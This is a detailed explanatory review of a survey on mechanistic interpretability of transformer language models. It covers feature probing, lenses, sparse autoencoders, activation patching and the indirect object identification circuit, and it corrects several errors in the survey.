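# "A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models" by Rai and colleagues

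## What the review is and how it divides the field

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network by working out what its internal parts compute. Training a language model produces a very large set of numbers, but no written description of how those numbers turn a question into an answer. Researchers try to recover that procedure, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) wrote *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* to teach this work to newcomers.

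Daking Rai, a doctoral student at George Mason University, wrote the survey with Ziyu Yao, an assistant professor there. Their co-authors were Shi Feng of George Washington University, Abulhair Saparov of Purdue University, and Yilun Zhou, who was at Salesforce Research in 2024 and at Datadog AI Research by the latest revision. They wrote it for new doctoral students, who need a quick way into the field, and for experienced practitioners, who may want help planning a study.

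The survey grew from 11 pages in its first version, of 2 July 2024, to nearly 50 pages of main text in the revision of 13 October 2025. Rai and colleagues had also revised it twice in March 2025. They promised a roadmap for beginners in their first abstract, but that roadmap had procedures only for studying features and circuits (both defined below). In the 2025 revisions they added a procedure for studying universality and a set of worked case studies, and began to call their whole approach "task-centric".

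No journal appears to have accepted the survey so far. But Yao and Rai (2025) used its outline for their *ICML 2025 Tutorial on Mechanistic Interpretability for Language Models*, taught at one of the main machine-learning conferences, and asked people to cite the preprint.

### Inside a transformer

The survey covers transformer-based language models. These models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words; the name "Dursley" might be split into "D", "urs" and "ley". Given a sequence of tokens, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

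It begins by looking up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two sublayers. The attention sublayer contains several attention heads, components that move information from earlier tokens to the current one. The feed-forward sublayer then processes each token's vector separately. Both sublayers add their output to what was already there:

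h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

Here h(l) is a token's vector after layer l, a(l) is the output of that layer's attention sublayer, and f(l) is the output of its feed-forward sublayer. The running vector h is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies h by an unembedding matrix to get a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities.

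An attention head decides what to move by comparing vectors. It multiplies the current token's vector by a learned matrix to get a "query", and multiplies the vectors of the current and earlier tokens by two more matrices to get a "key" and a "value" for each. The better a token's key matches the query, the more weight its value gets in the head's output. The feed-forward sublayer is simpler: two learned matrices with a nonlinear function between them. It acts on the sum of h(l−1) and a(l). (The 2024 version had it act on a(l) alone, which is wrong for standard transformers, and the authors later corrected the wording.)

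The additions in the equation matter to this field because they let researchers ask what any single part of the model contributed. Written out over all layers, the equation gives the final vector as the original token vector plus every sublayer's output. A component in layer 2 can also affect one in layer 5 directly, because layer 5 receives a sum that still contains layer 2's output. Rai and colleagues point out that most researchers who trace circuits therefore treat links between distant layers as real connections. The equation is slightly simplified, since it leaves out position information and layer normalisation, a rescaling step.

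An activation is the vector of numbers that some part of the model produces while processing an input. Rai and colleagues also call it a representation. A neuron is one coordinate of an activation.

### Features, circuits and universality

The survey's three objects of study come from a 2020 article by the researcher Chris Olah and colleagues, who were then studying image classifiers.

A feature is a property of the input that a human can understand and that the model's activations encode. Given the token "dog", a model might encode "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". A list of features shows what information is present at some point in the model, but not how the model extracted that information or what it does with it next.

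If a model is treated as a graph, with nodes that compute things and edges that carry results between them, a circuit is the part of the graph that carries out a specific behaviour. Olah and colleagues originally used features as the nodes. Later researchers mostly used the outputs of attention heads and feed-forward sublayers. Rai and colleagues accept both, along with looser accounts of how information flows through a model. Under this broad definition, two papers can each report "the circuit" for the same behaviour while listing different kinds of parts.

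Their example is the induction circuit, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues found in a toy language model in 2021. It continues repeated sequences. Given "Mr D urs ley was thin and bold. Mr D", the model predicts "urs", and it takes two attention heads to do so:

1. At the token "urs", a "previous token head" adds to the residual stream the information that the token just before was "D".
2. When the model reaches the second "D", an "induction head" in a later layer searches for a place where the preceding token was "D". It finds "urs" and raises the score of "urs" as the next token.

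Neither head could do this alone, because the induction head depends on information that the other head writes to the residual stream. The explanation therefore has to describe the circuit the two heads form, rather than just label each head.

Universality is the degree to which similar features and circuits appear in different models or tasks. It matters because researchers made many of the field's early discoveries in toy or small models. Those discoveries carry over to large models that nobody has examined if the same kinds of features and circuits recur there. Otherwise, researchers have to interpret each model, and perhaps each task, from scratch.

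### The roadmap

The survey centres on a "Beginner's Roadmap" that turns each object of study into a type of project with steps, ending with an evaluation of the result.

| Type of study | Typical question | Steps before evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Feature study, targeted | Does this activation encode feature F? | Form a hypothesis; verify it |
| Feature study, open-ended | What features does this activation encode? | Observe (gather evidence about the activation); explain (label the features) |
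| Circuit study of a behaviour | Which parts of the model produce this behaviour, and how? | Choose the behaviour and a dataset; define the graph; locate the important nodes and edges; explain each component |
| Circuit study of a component | What does this attention head or sublayer do? | Go straight to explaining the component |
| Universality study | Do these features or circuits appear elsewhere? | Choose features or circuits; choose whether to vary the model or the task; run the feature or circuit studies |

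The rows overlap. A universality study consists of feature or circuit studies repeated under different conditions. A component study skips the first three steps of a behaviour study, but a head that copies names in one kind of sentence may do something else elsewhere, and Rai and colleagues warn that a full account of a component usually means repeating the explanation across several tasks.

For each step, Rai and colleagues list the available techniques and their strengths and weaknesses. They then go through published studies to show which parts of each study correspond to which step.

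### Is it organised by task?

Rai and colleagues include a table comparing their review with other surveys already available to newcomers. They class two 2024 surveys as "technique-centric": one by Javier Ferrando and colleagues, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* by Leonard Bereska and Efstratios Gavves. They also find the coverage of applications narrow, since Ferrando and colleagues do not focus on them and Bereska and Gavves concentrate on safety.

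That description of Bereska and Gavves is roughly fair, although their review covers the wider interpretability landscape and core concepts and hypotheses before it gets to methods. They in turn described the survey by Rai and colleagues as a concise, technical introduction, which fit the 11-page version better than it fits the present one.

Rai and colleagues argue for their arrangement on the grounds that a new student tends to arrive with a question, such as whether a model represents the fact that a text is in French. A catalogue of techniques leaves the student to work out which ones could answer it, while a roadmap that starts from the question can lead to a short list of suitable techniques and then to a way of checking the answer. This is a good argument, and the step-by-step procedures are the most useful part of the survey.

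"Task-centric" is still a somewhat generous description of the survey. Its three top-level tasks are the three objects of study that the 2024 version took from Olah and colleagues, with procedures added. A section organised by technique comes before the detailed procedures and is about as long as they are (some 13 pages against 12). Correcting a fact that a model has stored, steering its output and making it safer, which many people would call tasks, appear near the end as applications. A reader who wants to stop a model from producing toxic text will find examples there of what others have done, but no procedure to follow.

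In the October 2025 table, Rai and colleagues also class *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey and colleagues, 2025) as task-centric, though it is organized differently from their survey. It discusses what is wrong with current methods, how to apply them to particular goals, and the social and technical problems around the field. Its "tasks" are problems for the field to solve, whereas Rai and colleagues use the word for a kind of question that one researcher can ask about one model.

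*Locate, Steer, and Improve* by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) is a survey whose main purpose is changing the model. It begins with the parts of a model that one can act on, then covers methods for locating the parts responsible for a behaviour, methods for steering the model through those parts, and finally uses, grouped under alignment, capability and efficiency. Circuit discovery, a whole branch of the roadmap in Rai and colleagues' older survey, is one of six locating methods here, and universality has no branch of its own.

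The two surveys show this difference in how they treat ablation, which means removing a component's output, for instance by setting it to zero. Rai and colleagues present ablation as a way to find out whether a component matters. Zhang and colleagues list it twice, as a method of diagnosis and as a method of steering, noting that the operation is the same and only the purpose differs. Rai and colleagues also include steering in their procedure for studying features, but they use it as a test. If turning a feature up changes the output in the expected way, the feature is more likely to be real.

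Zhang and colleagues credit the survey by Rai and colleagues, among others, with starting to connect understanding to use, but complain that these reviews do not define methods clearly enough for practical work and that their coverage of applications is patchy and too general to act on. The complaint about applications is fair, for the reason just given. The complaint about methods is harder to accept, at least for the October 2025 text, which has tables listing the advantages and limits of techniques for feature and circuit studies. (Zhang and colleagues cite the survey by its 2024 date.) Their own survey is also organized by technique below the top level. It is probably the better starting point for fixing a model, and the survey by Rai and colleagues for learning how to explain one and how to tell whether the explanation is sound.

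### What counts as "mechanistic"

Any survey of this field has to decide what belongs in it, and researchers disagree about that. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability" in use:

- research that explains a model's behaviour through causal mechanisms inside it (the narrow technical definition);
- any research that describes a model's internals (the broad technical definition);
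- any research from one particular community, which grew up around concern about AI risk (the narrow cultural definition);
- all interpretability research in AI, especially on language models (the broad cultural definition).

Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most influenced an image classifier's output. The distinction made sense in computer vision, but it became confusing when Olah's circle turned to language models in 2021, because specialists in language processing had been examining model internals since at least 2016. The newcomers mostly shared their work on blogs, forums and chat servers until mid-2023, and many established researchers did not know it existed. Complaints followed that the newcomers had reinvented existing methods.

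Saphra and Wiegreffe give an example of how unclear the boundary became. A popular guide by Neel Nanda, a leading figure in the newer community, counted activation patching (replacing an activation to see how the output changes) as mechanistic. The guide credited the technique to a paper on editing facts in models, yet classed that paper as not mechanistic. Some of their evidence for the wider split, a dispute within their own field, is weaker because it consists of social media posts and their own sorting of researchers by background and network.

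Rai and colleagues added a discussion of the dispute in their revisions, and their position is a little awkward. They describe the field as "bottom-up", meaning that researchers break a model into small components, understand those, and build up to the whole. Kowalska and colleagues (2025) describe it in much the same way in a later review. But Rai and colleagues concede that the distinction between bottom-up and top-down work is less clear in practice, and their own survey uses the broad technical definition, which covers any work that describes a model's internals, including top-down studies.

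Rai and colleagues more or less have to choose the broad definition, because their roadmap depends on it. Two of the techniques they recommend for studying features are probing, which trains a small classifier to detect a feature in activations, and vocabulary projection, which converts an activation into scores over output tokens. They acknowledge that both give only correlational evidence, so the narrow technical definition would exclude a study that used only these techniques. Some researchers want an even stricter definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that even the account of induction heads would fail this test, because it doesn't explain how the model recognises a repeating pattern.

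Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a stricter rule in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). An explanation must concern the network itself and not the system around it, refer to real entities inside the network, make testable predictions, and trace a continuous causal chain. A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), spells out these four conditions. A successful probe does not meet the last one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want researchers to be able to tell this kind of interpretability from others, but they don't consider the others useless. The looser rule is still more practical for a beginner's manual, because even a strictly causal study needs hypotheses to test, and correlational tools are an easy way to get them.

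## Finding features in a model's activations

For a targeted study, Rai and colleagues advise asking whether a specific part of the model encodes a specific feature. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether a language model registers that its input is Python code could ask whether the activation after layer 1, or even a single neuron, encodes the feature "is_python_code". The researcher then chooses a way to test this. A targeted study can only find features that someone thought to look for. An open-ended study does not have this limit, but it takes much more work.

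### Testing for a feature chosen in advance

The standard test is a probe. The researcher collects texts with and without Python code, runs the model on them, saves the activations and trains a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier also works on texts that were not in its training data, the activations carry information about the feature, though the model may never use it.

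What a probe detects also depends heavily on the examples that lack the feature. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) use the example of a probe for politicians. If the non-politician examples are random words, the probe may pick up a feature for people in general, since few random words are people's names. If all the examples are people's names, the probe can't distinguish "is a politician" from "is about politics".

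Patchscopes need no training. The researcher copies an activation from one run of a model into another run, whose prompt encourages the model to put the activation into words. To check whether the activation at the end of "Amazon's former CEO" encodes Jeff Bezos, Rai and colleagues suggest a second prompt made of repetitions ("cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?"), with the activation inserted at the question mark. If the model continues with "Jeff Bezos", the activation probably encoded the name. But the layers after the insertion might have derived the name from an activation that encoded only "former head of Amazon". It is also hard to write a good prompt for abstract features, such as grammatical ones.

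Distributed alignment search gives causal evidence. Suppose the hypothesis is that an activation encodes whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. The researcher needs pairs of prompts that differ in this respect, such as "The key on the cabinet" and "The keys on the cabinet", and then takes these steps:

1. Multiply both activations by a rotation matrix, which re-expresses them along new axes.
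2. Replace k of the new coordinates in the "keys" activation with those from the "key" activation.
3. Rotate the result back and let the model finish its run.

If the model now gives "is" a higher probability than "are", those k coordinates carry the subject's number in a form that affects the output. The rotation lets the method find features that don't line up with any single neuron. The method learns the rotation matrix from the paired prompts, adjusting it so that the swaps produce the expected outputs as often as possible.

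| Technique | What it needs | What a success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Labelled examples and a little training | The activation contains information about the feature (a correlation) |
| Patchscopes | A well-made prompt | A model can turn the activation into the expected words |
| Vocabulary projection | Nothing beyond the model | The activation points towards related output tokens (a correlation) |
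| Distributed alignment search | Paired prompts and a lot of computing | Changing part of the activation changes the output as predicted |

### A worked case: sparse probing

Rai and colleagues illustrate the targeted procedure with a study by Gurnee and colleagues, who tested for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The features came from ten categories, including the language of a text, parts of speech, and facts about people such as their occupation.

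Their probes could use at most k neurons. For most comparisons, they trained a probe, kept the neurons with the largest weights, and retrained on only those, repeating this to shrink the set from 256 neurons to one. If a probe works with one neuron, researchers know which neuron to study next.

According to the survey, the probes read the output of the feed-forward sublayer, but in the original study they read the hidden neurons between the sublayer's two matrices. The nonlinear function acts on each hidden neuron separately, which makes a single neuron more likely to be meaningful by itself. The sublayer's output goes into the residual stream, where there is no such reason to expect single coordinates to be meaningful.

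Gurnee and colleagues scored each probe by its precision (the share of its positive answers that are right) and its recall (the share of true cases that it finds), combined as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a test set has 1,000 French words, 300 of them nouns, and a neuron fires on exactly those nouns, then as a detector of French it has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.3 and an F1 score of about 0.46. High precision with low recall suggests that the neuron's feature is narrower than the hypothesized one. Gurnee and colleagues found a real example in the largest of their seven models, where their search for verb neurons turned up one that fired on most verbs but not on passive ones. High recall with low precision suggests either a broader feature or a neuron that represents several unrelated features.

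A high F1 score can also be misleading. One neuron scored above 0.95 as a detector of scientific paper titles, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of the rest were on section headings, which were so rare among the randomly chosen counterexamples that they barely affected the score.

To test for causation rather than just correlation, Gurnee and colleagues also set single neurons to zero. Doing this to a French neuron raised the smallest model's prediction error on French text by 8% and left its error on other languages almost unchanged. In the largest model, which has about 524,000 neurons rather than 12,000, it raised the error on French by only 0.2%. It seems that a model can have a neuron dedicated to a feature and still hardly depend on that neuron.

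### Reading an activation through the vocabulary

An open-ended study has no hypothesis to test, so the researcher has to gather evidence about an activation before putting a label on it. The cheapest way is the logit lens, which uses the unembedding matrix W_U to get token scores from an earlier layer's activation instead of the last one's:

LogitLens(h) = LayerNorm(h) W_U

If the highest-scoring tokens are "pancakes", "coffee" and "bread", the activation probably encodes something to do with breakfast.

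The logit lens formula assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates as the final layer, which is false in some models. In BLOOM, an open multilingual model, the top token in more than half of the earlier layers is often just the input token. The tuned lens fixes this by learning a linear translation for each layer, h → Ah + b, and applying the logit lens to the result. Training brings the translated scores closer to the model's final scores.

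Neither lens is likely to find features that help the model but do not resemble its next word. Rai and colleagues give the example of the prompt "English translation for nourriture is", which the model completes with "food". Its activations may well encode that "nourriture" is French, but a projection onto likely next tokens will show "food" and similar words.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a later lens, the J-lens, to show concepts that a model is ready to output as words, even if they are not the next word. It uses Jacobians, matrices that measure how a small change in an activation affects later results, and averages them over many positions in many texts. Some positions add mostly noise, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, reduce by grouping similar activations and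 discarding the groups that give poor readouts. A lens of this kind might show "French" where the logit lens shows only "food". It still produces tokens, so it works better for features that have a name.

### Sparse autoencoders

Another source of evidence is the text that makes a neuron fire. A neuron that fires only on French text is easy to label. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

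The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. The overlaps seldom cause confusion if few features are active at once. Gurnee and colleagues found what looked like an example in a Pythia model. Three neurons in one layer each responded to "social security" and to many other phrases, but the sum of their activations separated "social security" from nearly everything else.

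A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo this packing. It rewrites an activation h, which has d numbers, as a longer list f(h) of s numbers, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from the list:

f(h) = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f(h) + b_dec

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each number in f(h) belongs to one unit, and each unit has a direction, which is a column of W_dec. (With h as a column, W_enc has s rows and d columns, and W_dec the reverse; the survey prints both shapes the wrong way round.) Training minimises the average of

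‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |f_i(h)|

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty on activity. Without the penalty, the SAE could copy the activation into its longer list and reveal nothing.

To illustrate the penalty, suppose three units have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6), with no biases. The activation is (0.8, 0.6) and λ is 0.1.

- The first two units can rebuild it exactly, with strengths 0.8 and 0.6. The penalty is 0.1 × 1.4, so the loss is 0.14.
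- The third unit can rebuild it exactly alone, with strength 1. The loss is 0.10.
- The third unit with strength 0.95 leaves an error of 0.05² = 0.0025 and pays a penalty of 0.095. The loss is 0.0975.

The SAE therefore prefers one unit to two, as intended. But it also prefers a strength of 0.95 to the correct value of 1, and this systematic underestimate is known as feature suppression. (Reducing both strengths in the two-unit solution helps a little, but its loss stays at 0.135 or more.)

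TopK SAEs avoid the problem by dropping the penalty, which lowers the units' strengths. Instead, they keep the K strongest units for each activation and set the others to zero. In the example, with K = 1, the third unit can stay at 1.

Matryoshka SAEs address a different problem, which is that a large SAE may split a general feature, such as punctuation, into separate features for commas, full stops and question marks. Worse, a general feature may miss cases it should cover. For example, a unit for words beginning with "E" may not activate on "Elephant" because another unit covers elephants. A Matryoshka SAE trains a series of nested dictionaries together, and each has to reconstruct the activation using only its own units. The smallest dictionary can't rely on an elephant unit that only a larger one contains, so its general features are more likely to cover every case they should.

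In explaining the conflict between the two terms of the loss, Rai and colleagues mistakenly write that greater sparsity "can reduce reconstruction loss". Greater sparsity tends to increase that loss. If the example had only the units (1, 0) and (0, 1), using both would give no error, while using one would leave an error of at least 0.36. The rest of their discussion, including the account of feature suppression, describes the relationship correctly.

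### Labelling the units and checking the labels

Training an SAE yields thousands of unlabeled units. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on 8 billion activations from a one-layer model with 512 neurons. They tried dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 units and studied a dictionary of 4,096 units in detail. For each unit, they built a page showing the texts that activated it, the output tokens it made more or less likely, and the effect of removing it. Human raters used these pages to label each unit and score the label, partly by rating their confidence in it from 0 to 3.

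Neuronpedia, a public website, offers similar pages for many open models, so a beginner can start labelling without doing the training first. On the page for one unit from layer 8 of GPT-2 small, the tokens that gain most include "liness" and "clean", so the unit may relate to cleanliness. The tokens that lose most, such as "yip" and "sson", have no obvious theme. For many units, the site also shows a label written by a language model and lets users test whether the unit responds to their own text.

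In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI devised a way to score automatic labels. One language model writes an explanation from the texts that activate a unit most strongly. A second model uses only this explanation to predict how strongly the unit responds to each token of a text. The closer the predictions are to the real activations, the higher the score. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several cooperating AI agents to separate a neuron's different meanings and revise the explanation when its predictions fail. The resulting explanations scored higher than those from one-pass labelling in three open models.

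Labels based only on the strongest activations can be misleading. In 10 billion tokens of text, 16 of the 20 strongest activations of one Pythia neuron came from German words beginning with "Schönhe", but Gurnee and colleagues found that the neuron also responded to many unrelated phrases. Neuronpedia reduces this risk by showing examples of weak activations as well as strong ones.

Researchers can't check any of these findings against the right answer, because nobody has a list of the features that a model really contains. Instead, they judge a probe by its accuracy on new examples, an SAE by its reconstruction error, and a label by its prediction scores. Each of these proxies can look good when the finding is wrong. For example, a low reconstruction error shows that an SAE preserved the activation, but its units may play no part in the model's computation. Bricken and colleagues looked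 for a single metric to judge whether their SAE was working, but found none that satisfied them.

The best reason to worry is that probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point to such results in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, whose title refers to a 2009 experiment in which standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. Steering, the causal test that Rai and colleagues recommend, is worth doing, but a beginner should also run the whole procedure on an untrained copy of the model. If the results look just as convincing there, the original results are weak evidence of what the model learned.

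### Do neurons need untangling at all?

Rai and colleagues base their case for SAEs on polysemantic neurons, and they list polysemanticity as the main drawback of studying neurons directly. Several studies from 2026 challenge this. Like Gurnee and colleagues, these studies use "neurons" to mean the hidden units of the feed-forward sublayers.

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had already given a reason to distinguish polysemanticity from superposition. They imagined a model with one on-off neuron and four equally likely features, A to D, each followed by a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can predict A's token with certainty but must otherwise split its probability equally among the other three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss falls to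 ln 2, or about 0.69. Training would therefore favour the polysemantic neuron, even though the model has no superposition.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata had helped to find the circuit in an image classifier that introduced the idea of superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now thinks this was a misreading, because no later neuron reads the car feature back out of that combination of neurons. Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B counted each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". About 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. By contrast, the median neuron in the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied had scored 0 out of 14 for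 interpretability.

Cammarata admits that the percentage depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations one includes. The essay argues that neurons grow offshoots during training. For example, one that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Someone who knows this history can see a single job, but a rater who sees only the texts might well mark the neuron as polysemantic. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

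*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports firmer measurements from a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward blocks, or "experts". Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model could distinguish passages that made it fire from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, though, for the same reason that the paper-title neuron scored so well. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

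Those sparsity figures come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with the same limit of a 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but the number of neurons needed still grew, from about 14,000 to about 286,000 across the Gemma 3 family. Even if every one of those neurons had a clear label, a person would have to read up to about 286,000 labels for one token.

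In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in Anthropic's fellows programme, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John" (the tool is John the Ripper). In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

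This result explains the earlier observation that neurons fire on unrelated inputs. The observation still holds, so a label based only on those inputs will often be poor, as Bricken and colleagues found. The survey recommends combining activating texts with vocabulary projection, which solves part of the problem because the projection would have a good chance of showing "John".

The survey turns to SAEs because neurons are polysemantic, a step that now looks too quick. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE units. A beginner studying those sublayers can reasonably start with the neurons, which need no extra training and introduce no reconstruction error. SAEs are still more clearly useful in the residual stream, where there is no special reason to expect single coordinates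 to be meaningful.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A researcher who already knows which feature to look for and has labelled examples should therefore still train a probe.

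## Tracing circuits and checking whether they recur

Rai and colleagues illustrate circuit tracing with a study of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) asked how the model completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary".

Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI), because Mary is the indirect object. John is the subject, and his name appears twice. (Rai and colleagues call John the direct object, even in the October 2025 revision, but the direct object is the drink.)

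### Choosing a behaviour and a graph

The first step is choosing a behaviour that the model performs well, since a model that mostly fails may have no consistent mechanism to find. Across 100,000 generated sentences, GPT-2 Small scored Mary's name above John's 99.3% of the time. But its average probability for the correct name was only 49%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model and task. The circuit that Wang and colleagues looked for only has to explain why the model scores "Mary" above "John", not why it produces a name rather than a word like "the".

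The second step is to define the graph. Wang and colleagues treated each attention head at each token position as a separate node, so that one head could have different functions at different positions. Other researchers use one node per head for the whole sentence, which gives a smaller graph, or use SAE features as nodes, which gives a more detailed one.

The IOI graph leaves out the feed-forward sublayers. This omission matters because the model could no longer do the task when Wang and colleagues disabled all of these sublayers after the first.

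### Patching activations

To locate the important nodes and edges, researchers change activations and see what happens to the output. The standard method, activation patching, takes three runs. Rai and colleagues illustrate it with subject-verb agreement:

1. Run the clean prompt, "The keys on the cabinet". The model's score for "are" over "is" is 0.25.
2. Run a corrupted prompt, which has "key" instead of "keys". The score is −0.3, so the model now prefers "is".
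3. Run the clean prompt again, but replace one activation with its value from the corrupted run.

The gap between the first two runs is 0.55. In the survey's two example patched runs, the score falls to 0.05 and −0.01, so the first patch removes 0.20 of the gap (about 36%) and the second removes 0.26 (about 47%).

Patching also works in the other direction, by copying a clean activation into the corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the first direction noising and the second denoising, and warn that they test different things. Noising corrupts one part of a clean run to test whether that part is necessary, while denoising restores one part of a corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient.

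Suppose component C needs input from both A and B. Noising A breaks the behaviour, but denoising A doesn't restore it, because B is still corrupted. If C needs only one of the two, noising A has no effect, because B still provides the input, while denoising A restores the behaviour. A researcher who runs only one kind of patch can therefore miss components that matter.

Denoising can also make a circuit look smaller than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" by using an attention head to combine the two words and a later neuron to recognise the pair. Restoring only the neuron's clean value recovers the answer, because that value already includes the head's contribution.

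The replacement value need not come from a matched prompt. There are three common choices:

- **Zero ablation** sets the activation to zero. Zero has no special meaning inside a model, and later components may rely on the activation's usual average. Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results.
- **Mean ablation** uses the average over many prompts. This removes what varies between prompts and keeps what is constant. But the average may itself be a value that the model never produces. Some models represent the days of the week as points around a circle, and the average of those seven points is the centre, which is not a day.
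- **Resampling ablation** uses the activation from another prompt, as in the example above. The value is one the model really produces, although it may still clash with the rest of the run.

A researcher using a corrupted prompt also has to remember what it changes. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that distinguish the two people, but misses components that represent the answer as a country, because both answers are countries.

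### Measuring the effect

Researchers usually measure the effect of a patch by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. For IOI, this is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". GPT-2 Small's average difference is 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of "Mary".

The logit difference isolates the choice between the two names, because anything that raises both logits equally cancels out. Logits also suit the model's structure better than probabilities do. The final vector is a sum of contributions from different components, and logits preserve that sum, apart from the rescaling by layer normalisation. Probabilities, by contrast, flatten out near 0 and 1. If only two tokens are possible, increasing the logit difference from 5 to 8 raises the probability only from 99.3% to 99.97%, so a component with a large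 effect could look unimportant.

The logit difference is a poor metric when many answers are correct. For sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", any ending above 41 is valid, so researchers instead compare the total probability of valid and invalid endings. The logit difference can also miss damage, because it stays the same when a patch lowers the logits of both answers equally. Comparing the whole output distribution, usually by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, would detect this.

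### The indirect object circuit

Patching a head normally affects everything after it, so we can't tell from the result whether the head acts on the output directly or through other heads. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate direct effects from indirect ones. They changed a head's output only along chosen paths to a target, and kept the change from passing through other attention heads. They took the replacement activations from sentences of the same form with three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated.

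They started at the output and worked backwards:

1. Patching the paths from each head straight to the logits showed that three heads strongly favoured "Mary". They called these name mover heads. Two others, the negative name mover heads, pushed the other way.
2. Patching the paths into the name movers' queries, which determine where those heads look, revealed four "S-inhibition" heads (S stands for subject). They steer the name movers away from "John".
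3. Patching the paths into the S-inhibition heads' values revealed heads that detect the repeated name. Some look directly from the second "John" to the first. Others are induction heads, which work with previous token heads as in the induction circuit described earlier.

The resulting algorithm detects which name appears twice, rules it out and copies the remaining name. It involves 26 of the model's 144 heads.

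Rai and colleagues oversimplify this search, writing as if path patching from every head to the logits had identified all 26 heads. That sweep found only a handful. Wang and colleagues found most of the others by repeating the search one step further back, and eight "backup" name movers appeared only after they had disabled the original three. Disabling those three lowered the logit difference by just 5%, because the backups took over.

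### Explaining what a head does

Once a head is identified as part of the circuit, the researcher needs to form a hypothesis about what it does and then test it. On average, the name movers put 0.59 of their attention on "Mary", which suggests that they might copy whatever name they attend to.

To test this, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name, after the first feed-forward sublayer, and multiplied it by the matrices that determine what the head outputs. This simulates the head attending only to that name. They then converted the result into token scores and checked whether the same name was among the top five. The name was in the top five more than 95% of the time for each of the three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

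They also tested what information the repetition-detecting heads' outputs carry. Replacing these outputs with ones from sentences that changed the position information reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. With sentences that had a different repeated name in the same position, the effect was under 8% of that. So the outputs mainly carry the position of the first "John", and very little about the name itself. Induction heads are known for a different function, predicting the next token of a repeated sequence.

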